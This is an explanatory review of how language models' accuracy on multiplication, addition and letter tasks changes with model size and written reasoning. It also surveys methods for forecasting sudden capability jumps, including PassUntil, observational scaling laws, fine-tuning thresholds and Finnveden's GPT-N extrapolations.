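Models that answer at once have improved a lot since GPT-3. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave small open models 16,991 multiplication problems and allowed ten tokens for each answer. Qwen3.5-2B, with about 2 billion parameters, got 66.6% right on the set containing every product of one- and two-digit numbers in which the first number has no more digits than the second. It must have solved at least about 63% of the problems with two two-digit numbers, even if it got all the others in the set right. The largest GPT-3 model, with nearly 90 times as many parameters, scored 29% on its version of that two-digit test.

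Accuracy still falls quickly as the numbers get longer. Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of problems with two three-digit numbers. Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, went from 40% with two two-digit numbers to 2.6% with two three-digit numbers, and to 0.8% when one of them had four digits. Many of the wrong answers were close. Qwen3.5-2B's were off by 1.1% on average, and when its tens digit was wrong, it was still odd or even as it should have been 93% of the time, against 44% by chance. Models from other families showed no such pattern in the tens digit.

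Leading models can answer much longer problems directly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested thirteen models on 1,000 products of two four-digit numbers. They switched off reasoning, put ten solved examples in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer.

| Model | Correct without written steps, 4 × 4 digits |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99.3% |
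| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.2% |

The figures are a weak basis for ranking models, although the difference between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 looks like a jump in direct answering. The researchers could not control how each provider ran its model, and they could not make GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 begin the reply with the answer, which may have biased the results. When they ran Qwen3.5-397B themselves, it scored only 90.6%.

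*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) is the most useful source on how accuracy changes with length. It measures a problem's difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two numbers by the number of nonzero digits, so two four-digit numbers without zeros score 8 × 8, or 64. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, and the curves imply the accuracies below for typed problems without zeros. The last row gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's measured accuracy instead, because the model made no mistakes in this range.

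| Correct, % | 2 × 2 digits | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99 | 91 | 18 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100 | 97 | 72 | 8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 98 | 67 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 99 | 68 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The curves explain between 38% and 64% of the variation in outcomes, so the individual figures are rough. Accuracy is close to perfect up to three digits and close to zero at five, which gives the familiar S-curve, but with problem length instead of model size on the horizontal axis.

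Gemini 3.1 Pro began to fail only when multiplying numbers of around ten digits each. It also used at least ten times as many output tokens as the other models, and took over an hour on a set of problems that they finished in minutes. Balter and colleagues do not state the reasoning settings, and Gemini differs from the other models in many other ways, but writing out more steps is the obvious explanation for most of the gap.

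*LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test on a web page last updated in June 2026, asked models for seven products, five times each. The hardest was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, whereas in May 2025 no model had solved the hardest problem. Part of that improvement may be spurious, because the earlier answer key contained a rounded value, so an exact answer would have been marked wrong. One problem per length is also very little to go on, particularly when the hardest uses a well-known pair of numbers that may appear in training text.

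The ideal evidence would be one current model's scores on the same multiplication problems, at every length, with and without written steps, but no such scores turned up for the leading models of 2026. For competition mathematics, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that the best models it tested had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person about 3.5 minutes when they answered without written reasoning. It guessed that with written reasoning they could do the same for problems that take a person several hours. Only the first figure is based on measurement, but the gap is so wide that even a large error in the guess would hardly change the comparison.

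### Counting, reversing and unscrambling letters

Writing out the steps should help with letter tasks because it spreads the work over more tokens and can separate a word into its letters. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tests direct counting with prompts like "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the next token has to be the count. A model that first writes the word as d, i, s, t and so on makes each letter its own token, and can keep a running tally of the i's that ends at three. To reverse the word, it can copy the letters in the opposite order. Unscrambling gains less from this, because the model still has to search for the word after separating the letters.

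A model that knows the letters in a word still needs a procedure for working with them. *CharBench* finds that accuracy at counting a letter depends more on how often the letter occurs than on how the tokenizer cuts the word, so much of the difficulty must lie in the counting itself. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports that adding spelling information to a model's tokens raised letter-counting scores by 14.8% but did not help with reversal, though the test included only 100 words to reverse. The paper's explanation is that reversal takes a sequence of operations as well as knowledge of the letters.

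Evidence on current models is thin. In mid-2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* listed counting characters among the simple problems that confused the most advanced models. Researchers still use such tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically generated problems, includes letter counting and backward spelling, and *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses scrambled words such as "ceahb" for "beach". But for the leading models of 2026, we found no published accuracy on reversing or unscrambling, with or without written steps, and no comparison of the two ways of answering on letter counting. A reasoning model that spells a word out first can probably reverse it almost perfectly, but this is a guess based on the mechanism, not a measured result.

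### How far a small gain in reliability goes

The longer the working, the more each step's reliability matters. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from the simplest case, in which a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of finishing t steps without error is then p^t, as with exact match, and the number of steps at which that chance falls to s is

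H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps with a 50% chance of no mistake | Steps with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the length of task it can complete by ten. On a test of single steps, the same improvement is a gain of less than one percentage point and would look as if progress had stopped.

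To measure this, the researchers designed a task in which the model only has to carry out steps, without deciding what to do next or recalling any facts. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "table" is 12 and "cloud" is −40, the total after those two turns is −28.

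They ran the task on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering directly. Every model except the two smallest was nearly perfect on the first turn. Larger models then kept going for considerably longer, although even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of an unbroken run by turn 15. An even chance at 15 turns corresponds to about 95.5% per turn, well short of the near-perfect first turn. (The first turn is also the easiest, because the total starts at zero and the model has nothing to add.)

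A second experiment put many words into a single turn and measured how many a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written steps, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 managed more than six, even with 670 billion and about a trillion parameters. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the formula, Claude's result corresponds to 99.95% accuracy per step and GPT-5's to 99.99%. The fivefold difference in length therefore comes from a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step, which is too small for an ordinary test of single sums to detect.

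These models date from 2025, and the task is artificial. A model can also add the numbers in groups instead of one after another, so the counts don't measure how long a chain of dependent steps it can follow.

### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for. Sinha and colleagues considered two explanations. Models might get worse as the text gets longer, or they might make more mistakes after seeing their own mistakes. To separate these, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

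When the record contained no errors, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the share of wrong answers in the record rose, accuracy fell further, even in the very large models. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training on next-token prediction, since a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake.

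Self-conditioning makes the formula easy to misuse. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time until its first mistake and 90% of the time afterwards. Over 1,000 steps it will average about 91%, and putting 91% into the formula predicts a 50% chance of no mistakes at 7 steps. The true figure is 69 steps, because the lower accuracy applies only after the first mistake. Estimating p from the first step gives too high a figure if accuracy declines with length. Self-conditioning matters most in tasks where the model can recover from a mistake, because it makes recovery less likely.

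Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reward-based training may have led them to produce the right answer instead of the likeliest continuation. Alternatively, it may help that they work out each turn without their earlier reasoning in the context. The second explanation has some support, because removing the earlier turns also helped models without thinking, whereas telling a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

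An error in a long calculation doesn't always make further errors more likely. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on adding numbers of up to 100 digits and writing only the answer. All of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Carrying mistakes clustered in columns where the digits add up to 9 or 10, where being off by one can change the carry. For several models, these mistakes occurred roughly as if each such column had an independent chance of error, much as the simple formula assumes. Many other mistakes came from misaligning the two numbers. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which is when its tokenizer splits the numbers into equal groups.

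### A jump without a larger model

DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps of the running-total task when it had to answer directly. R1, its thinking version, completed more than 100. The two models have the same number of parameters, so a graph of scores against parameter count would show V3 near the bottom and R1 far above it at the same point on the horizontal axis. R1's extra training used more compute, so the models differ somewhat in scale, but the main change was in how the model reached its answer.

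A tool can do the same with no further training. A model that can run code only has to write one line containing 347 * 86, and an ordinary processor computes the product. The length of the numbers then hardly matters, because the model only has to copy them correctly. In the addition tests, Bie and colleagues also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, and it did far better than it did without it. It still made some mistakes because it either didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

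Training a model to use a particular method can also make it less accurate. Balter and colleagues trained two Qwen models on roughly 1,000 worked examples of each of three ways to multiply: in columns, by splitting a number into parts, or by rounding and correcting. On 144 new problems per method, the smaller model went from wrong to right once and from right to wrong 113 times. For the larger model, the counts were 4 and 117. Training on the general format of worked solutions, without a particular method, caused a similar drop, so the harm probably came more from the imposed style than from the arithmetic.

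Training compute, the usual horizontal axis, doesn't include the computation a model does when answering or the tools it uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have the same horizontal position whether it wrote ten tokens or ten thousand before answering, and whether or not it had a calculator.

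## Forecasting when one task will jump

A forecast for a single task must specify how the model will answer, because a model that fails at multiplication when it answers directly may succeed with written steps or a calculator. The forecaster then tries to predict a larger model's score from the scores of some existing models. If those scores are all close to zero, extending them in a straight line misses any jump.

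The simplest forecasting method requires only asking a model the same question many times. Other methods require the model's probabilities, results from dozens of models, or access to the parameters. Most of the evidence comes from back-tests, in which researchers set aside the results of existing larger models and try to predict them from smaller ones.

### Sampling until an answer is right

A model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers to the same question vary. An ordinary test uses only one answer per question and can hardly distinguish a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts from one that never succeeds. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced PassUntil, which keeps sampling answers to a question until r of them are right. If that takes K samples, the estimated success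 rate is r / K. They set r to 1 or 2 and capped the number of samples at a large value such as 100,000.

Tiny success rates are useful only with a rule for extending them to larger models. Hu and colleagues assume, as in the argument about exact match, that the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N. That gives

success rate = e^(−c × N^−α)

where c and α are constants. Taking logarithms, −ln(success rate) equals c × N^−α, so every tenfold increase in size multiplies −ln(success rate) by the same factor.

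Suppose a model with 30 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with 300 million succeeds once in 2,400. The values of −ln(success rate) are 11.5 and 7.8, so the factor is 0.68. Applying this factor three more times gives the last three rows of the table below.

| Parameters | −ln(success rate) | Success rate | Right answers expected on 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 11.5 | 0.001% | 0.02 |
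| 300 million | 7.8 | 0.04% | 0.8 |
| 3 billion | 5.3 | 0.5% | 10 |
| 30 billion | 3.6 | 2.8% | 57 |
| 300 billion | 2.4 | 9.0% | 180 |

On an ordinary test, the two smallest models would probably each get zero or one answer right, which is too few to extrapolate from. But the forecast is sensitive to the slope. A factor of 0.68 corresponds to an α of 0.17, the value in one of Hu and colleagues' fits. They found an α of 0.29 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. With that slope and the same starting point, the 300-billion-parameter model would score 45% instead of 9%.

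For their back-test, the researchers trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller models' results to predict the largest model's success rate. They fitted either one curve to the average success rate or a separate curve to each question's success rate. Where small models had too few successes on a question, the researchers used the loss on the right answer to help estimate the rate.

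| Task | Actual success rate at 2.4B | Predicted with one curve | Predicted with a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights an error of 0.05%, the best of the four results that use a separate curve for each question. The worst is 19%, on Emoji Movie, where the model has to name a film from a string of emoji. These are good predictions for such small rates. However, the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, or about 2.6 times the training compute, and it never scored above 6%. The back-test therefore covers only low scores and gives no direct evidence that the method can predict a rise from there to 80%.

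The law also failed on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to follow a deliberately odd pattern from a few examples. Hu and colleagues found that success rates on those five rose faster than the law predicts. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 samples, which left too few data points to judge.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* proves that if the success rate on each step of a task follows the law, progress on the whole task slows down, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits it. Having several steps therefore would not explain the acceleration. The paper suggests instead that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task. For example, the model in the first table could have a second mechanism whose −ln(success rate) starts at 20 and halves with every tenfold increase in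 size. At 30 million parameters, this mechanism would succeed about once in 500 million attempts, too rarely for practical sampling to detect. At 300 billion, it would succeed 29% of the time, compared with 9% for the original mechanism. The two-mechanism curve fits the data better, but Hu and colleagues call their own check of the explanation superficial.

PassUntil also needs a task on which guessing almost never works. On a four-option test, every model succeeds within a few samples. Even long addition is a problem at these rates, since a fixed guess is occasionally right. Stopping at the first success (r = 1) also biases the estimate upwards, because a lucky early success gives a high estimate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, r / K averages more than ten times the true rate when r = 1, and about twice the true rate when r = 2. The bias at r = 1 shrinks as models improve, which would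 make their progress look slower than it is.

### Predicting the probability before the score

A forecaster who can see a model's probabilities doesn't need to sample. She can measure the probability of the right answer in small models, extend that trend to a larger one, and then convert the predicted probability into accuracy. For a sum with one right answer, the conversion is fairly simple: if the model samples its answer at random, its accuracy is the probability it gives to that answer. (One complication is that GPT-4's tokenizer can represent the string 123 as one, two or three tokens, and each version has its own probability.)

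The conversion is much harder for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues followed it step by step for five model families on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They began with the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, out of everything it could write. Next they kept only the probabilities of the listed options and rescaled them to add up to one. Finally they marked the answer right if the correct option had the highest probability.

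They checked at each stage how closely each question's result tracked training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and converting to right or wrong lowered the share further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns. The Brier score did not restore the correlation, because it also depends on the wrong options.

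Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if the other three have 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.5. Even a smooth trend in the right option's probability therefore does not determine accuracy.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve this. Suppose the right option always has a probability of 0.4 and the strongest wrong option averages 0.35. Accuracy is 100% if the wrong option has 0.35 on every question, but 50% if it has 0.5 on half the questions and 0.2 on the rest. A forecaster would therefore need to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be possible, since right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on wrong ones varied by several orders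 of magnitude, and they left the forecasting to future work.

This result measures how a relationship weakens and does not test a forecast against past data. It is less discouraging for arithmetic and unscrambling, where the model writes the answer without being given tempting alternatives. Wrong answers still matter on these tasks if the model always writes its most likely token, because a model that hasn't learned to carry can give 1043 a higher probability than the correct 1053. A forecaster can check for this by comparing the probability of the right answer with those of the usual mistakes.

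### Borrowing other people's models

Few forecasters can afford to train a family of models, but many developers publish theirs. These families differ in data and design, so the same training compute produces different abilities in each. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) puts the families on a common scale using their scores on other tests.

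"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" compares 77 models from 21 families using their scores on eight standard benchmarks. Three weighted combinations of those scores captured about 97% of the variation between models. Within each family, the main combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. The paper then fits a logistic curve that predicts accuracy on a target task from the three combinations. To make the horizontal axis of its plots easier to read, it converts each model's result into the compute that one of Meta's Llama 2 models would need to match it.

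For most tests, they fitted the curve on models that used no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted how stronger models would perform. Four of the target tasks came from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Task | Predicting from compute alone | Predicting from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
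| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Persian question answering | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions held up. This is stronger evidence than a back-test, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not exist yet.

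The fitted curves are smooth but differ greatly in steepness. Three-digit subtraction rises from 10% to 90% over a roughly sixfold increase in Llama-equivalent compute, while word unscrambling requires about a 160-fold increase.

Forecasting with this method is harder before any model scores above chance. Ruan and colleagues forecast the rise from models that performed poorly, but some of these were slightly above chance. If every score is exactly zero, a steep curve that begins just beyond the last model fits as well as a gentle one that begins much later. For the two arithmetic tasks, they had to cut the fitting range to a quarter of the usual compute, because otherwise too many models in that range were already near perfect and the forecast was trivial.

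The researchers' errors are also smaller than a forecaster should expect for models that don't exist yet, because the test models had already been built and their actual benchmark scores were available. For a future model, the forecaster must first predict those scores from compute, which adds error. A new way of training or answering could also mean that benchmark scores no longer predict performance on the target task.

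### Fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict a jump while all prompted models were still at chance. They found that fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the improvement start in weaker models, and that using more examples makes it start in even weaker ones. A forecaster can measure this shift with different amounts of data, then extrapolate back to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when prompted models will improve.

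They describe the score as flat until loss L falls to a threshold E, and then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the floor and A is the slope. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The method estimates the constants from many fine-tuned models, then sets D to the number of examples in the prompt to find the loss at which prompted models should begin to improve. The formula predicts where the rise starts, so it may be of limited use to someone who wants to know when accuracy will reach 90%.

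The back-test used saved copies from the training of three open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the formula to copies of the smallest model, then checked it against the larger two. They left out the small model's best copies to see how far ahead the forecast still worked.

| Benchmark | Subject | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times ahead |
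| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times ahead |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times ahead |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times ahead |

A forecast counted as successful if the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true threshold. This margin is generous because loss falls slowly as models grow. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues estimated that lowering Llama 2's loss by 0.15 would mean going from 70 billion parameters to about 325 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 is nearly a threefold error in model size. With all the small model's copies available, the forecasts were well within the margin, but those further ahead were less reliable. On GSM8K, one forecast failed although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded.

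The Llama 2 experiment used APPS, a difficult programming test. The 7B and 13B models scored 0.04%, and the 70B model scored 0.16%. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to test, so the prediction remains unverified.

Fine-tuning is the most promising of these methods for a task on which every prompted model fails, but it requires access to the parameters and a supply of solved examples. Some fine-tuned models must also succeed, or there is no threshold to measure. Muffo and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on 12,000 sums in ordinary tokens, and it still got every five-digit addition wrong. Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up learning that scale would bring anyway, or it might reveal an existing ability. A forecaster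 would have more reason to trust the extrapolation in the first case.

### Opposite trends that cancel

A flat average score can hide changes in performance on different groups of questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on multiple-choice tasks and grouped the questions by how well the smaller models did on them. On the easy questions, performance improved with compute, then got worse, then improved again. On the hard ones, it got worse before it improved. Together, these patterns can produce a jump in the average.

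| | Smallest model | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half of the questions | 35% | 42% | 36% | 60% |
| Hard half | 15% | 8% | 14% | 30% |
| All questions | 25% | 25% | 25% | 45% |

Wu and Lo found patterns of this kind in six tasks, including MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic. They suggest that a hard question often contains a trap that a slightly better model falls into. One MMLU question asks which way heat "doesn't" flow. The smaller models gave the right option an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to an option that would be right without the "doesn't". For the easy questions, they point to double descent, a known effect in which a neural network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

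Part of the pattern could come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo ranked them with the same small models whose trends they then plotted. Many models that score near chance share biases, such as a preference for option A, and questions where a shared bias gives the right answer will look easy. Models that differ from the majority will do worse on those questions and better on the "hard" ones, even if no model has learned anything. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting another would be a fairer check.

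The Slice-and-Sandwich forecasting method fits one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using a continuous score based on the probability of the right option. It then extends both curves past the threshold, averages them, and converts the average into accuracy. On MMLU, arithmetic and Persian question answering, its forecasts were closer to the later rise than those from a logistic curve fitted directly to accuracy.

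But the researchers chose the threshold by hand after seeing where accuracy rose, and used it to decide which models to fit. A forecaster looking at a flat line wouldn't know whether the last available model was just below the threshold or far from it. The curve for the easy questions is a fifth-degree polynomial, which can bend sharply just outside the data. Wu and Lo report that the easy curves tended to predict too much and the hard curves too little, so the errors partly offset each other in the averages. Grouping questions by difficulty is still a useful diagnostic, even if the polynomials aren't worth copying.

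### Fitting the scores themselves

The most direct method draws a curve through the accuracies and extends it. An ordinary power law can't follow a flat stretch and then a rise, so Ethan Caballero and others proposed broken power laws in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

where x is scale and y is the measure of performance. The constant d sets where the break comes, f how gradual it is, and c₁ how much the slope changes. When x is far below d, the last bracket is almost exactly 1. Results from that range therefore contain practically no information about d, f or c₁, and the formula can describe a jump much better than it can foresee one. Snell and colleagues make the same distinction. In their account, direct fits can be highly accurate once models have started to improve, and OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 reached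 1,000 times ahead in compute on abilities of that sort.

Jakub Krajewski and others are more optimistic about predicting accuracy directly. Their December 2025 paper, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fits a power law to the logarithm of accuracy, much as PassUntil does with success rates. They argue that predicting loss first adds a second source of error. Earlier in 2025, Nicholas Lourie and others had concluded that performance on many tasks does not scale predictably. Both findings can be true if predictability depends on the task, the range of models and how consistently a developer trains them.

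*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the score that only about 2% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute exceed after further training. The analysis covers thousands of models and six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimate is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83% on a test of following instructions.

The researchers tested whether such estimates last by fitting curves to one period's models and checking them against the next period's. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, newer models scored above the curve too often because developers were getting more from the same compute. Within a year, a forecast that ties a jump in mathematical ability to a fixed number of FLOP may therefore predict the jump too late.

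These checks used newer models at amounts of compute already in the data, so they don't test predictions for larger models. Accounting for compute also helped less than one might expect, reducing the average calibration error from 3.6 percentage points with one constant for each benchmark to 2.2 with a logistic curve.

### An early warning within one training run

All these methods predict differences between models, but a developer may also want to know when an ability will appear during the current training run. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, tries to predict when induction will appear, separately for each seed. It uses the formation of the previous-token head, which induction heads rely on, as the early sign.

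In 30 small two-layer networks that differed only in random seed, induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, and the runs triggered it in almost the same order as they developed induction (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning. After calibrating on 15 of the seeds, Howe could give a 300-step range for each of the other 15, and induction appeared within the predicted range in all of them.

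He then fixed the rule before testing it on new networks. It covered 10 out of 10 events in wider networks, and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. The 975-step gap between the alarm and the event depended on the training settings, since halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the event, so an alarm at step 5,000 predicts an event at roughly step 5,950. A rule based on this proportion covered all five events in a further test.

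To count false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction. The simple alarm went off in none of those trained on the original language, but in all ten of those trained on a language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well as the attention head removed the false alarms, but finding this fix required knowing the mechanism.

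Howe acknowledges that the preprint covers only one ability, small networks and artificial languages, and that its predictions were registered in advance in Howe's own public repository rather than with a third party. Most abilities that people worry about have no known precursor, and a developer of a leading model usually has only one run, with no sister runs for calibration. No comparable precursor is available for addition in GPT-3, so the method could not have predicted that jump.

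### When every available model scores zero

A forecaster who has only scores of zero should first find out why they are zero. The model may be answering correctly too rarely for the test to detect, in which case more samples will reveal some correct answers. The probability it gives the right answer may be rising but still below that of a common mistake. Or the model may succeed once it can write out the steps, in which case the forecast depends as much on the prompt as on the next model.

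Easier versions of the task also provide evidence with little extra work. The 13B GPT-3 model did about as well on three-digit addition as the 2.7B model did on two-digit addition, so one more digit took a model 4.8 times as large. Someone who had only those models could have guessed that four-digit addition would reach a similar score at about 63B and five-digit addition at about 300B. The 175B model scored 25.5% on four digits and 9.3% on five, so the 300B guess would have been too high by a factor of about 1.7. One step between two model sizes is weak evidence for a forecast, and this calculation was made in hindsight, but it would have been far more accurate than extrapolating from the 13B model's 0.05%.

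If the parameters are available, the next step is to fine-tune the model on the task, using several amounts of data and more than one seed. If the fine-tuned model succeeds, prompted models may soon succeed too. Failure is weaker evidence that they won't, because the tokenization or the training examples may have caused it.

If no measure of performance improves with scale, the scores give almost no information about when a jump will come, whichever curve is fitted to them. The forecast then has to rely on how often similar tasks have risen from near zero. With 13 billion parameters, GPT-3 scored below 1% on five of its fifteen arithmetic and scrambling tests. With 175 billion, it scored between 9% and 27% on four of those, but still only 0.44% on reversed words. The four are all long addition or subtraction, so they count as perhaps one or two independent cases. With so little evidence,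 a reasonable forecast would give a probability of a jump for each tenfold increase in compute and leave a substantial probability that the next model also scores zero.

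## What narrow jumps imply for forecasts of AI as a whole

GPT-3 went from near zero to good at a few narrow tasks within one increase in model size. In 2020, Finnveden rejected the inference that a somewhat larger model could therefore become good at nearly everything at once, mainly because most of the other tasks that Brown and colleagues tested had improved steadily.

### Finnveden's curves

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plotted normalised scores in eleven categories against the logarithm of loss. It extended the trends both with a straight line and with a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 100% and is steepest at 50%. Scaling laws link loss to parameters and data, so any point on a curve could be converted into an amount of training compute.

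He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%, since progress usually slows near the top. He preferred the sigmoids as a middle guess, though he suspected they were slightly pessimistic because most of the data still looked straight. He kept the three outliers (arithmetic, scrambling and ANLI) in the average but didn't extend them in straight lines. He fit sigmoids to arithmetic and scrambling, but not to ANLI.

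The sigmoid fits for arithmetic and scrambling are unreliable. Finnveden pointed out that one can rarely locate an S-curve's midpoint from noisy data without many points after it, and here there were almost none. But these are only two of the eleven categories, so if both forecasts were 50 points too low, the forecast for the average would be 9 points too low.

He concluded that GPT-3's performance was roughly in line with the trend from smaller models. He thought near-perfect scores on these benchmarks would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, which would cost about $1 billion in 2020 prices, and that five or six orders would more likely than not be enough. He expected such a model to automate many specific tasks but not most of the economy.

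He also lowered his probability of being very surprised by "scaling alone". He still allowed for sudden algorithmic progress and sudden increases in spending, and thought GPT-3 was arguably an example of the latter. He added that further scaling might still surprise us if the tasks that transform society turn out to be as narrow as arithmetic.

Some of the steadiness of the average also comes from how researchers choose benchmarks, a selection effect that Finnveden partly acknowledged. They choose tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for the models available at the time, so most tasks in any average are already partway up their performance curves. Researchers rarely include a task on which every model scores zero.

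### Checks against PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

After Google published results for its 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, Finnveden updated his graph in *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022). He kept the sigmoids he had fitted to GPT-3 and added PaLM's scores.

| Compared with the trend | Categories |
|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE |
| Large gains, but no great surprise on an S-curve | ANLI |
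| On trend | Common-sense reasoning, reading |
| Below | Sentence completion, Winograd (pronouns), question answering |

PaLM's average was right on trend. Finnveden didn't treat this as strong evidence, because the weighting of the categories was arbitrary. Two years of better training methods should also have put PaLM above a trend based on 2020 methods, so a result on the trend may be slightly disappointing. He also had to infer PaLM's position on the horizontal axis from its size and training data, because Google hadn't reported a comparable loss.

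His comments cover seven of the eleven categories, but not arithmetic or scrambling. The check is therefore evidence about broad language tasks, and provides little evidence about whether arithmetic and scrambling followed their sigmoids. It also covered only a small increase in compute. PaLM used about 8 times as much training compute as the largest GPT-3 model, which had used about 13 times as much as the 13B model.

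In 2023 Finnveden added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, using newer scaling laws for the horizontal axis. The figures for PaLM-2's size and training data came from a press leak. Its effective compute was between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on how efficiently Google had trained it. The average was slightly above trend at the low end of that range and slightly below it at the high end, so it was on trend only to within a factor of about four in compute.

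For GPT-4, OpenAI had published scores on just four of the more than twenty benchmarks:

- school science questions (above trend)
- HellaSwag, choosing how a description continues (on trend)
- WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to (below trend)
- DROP, reading questions that often need some arithmetic (below trend)

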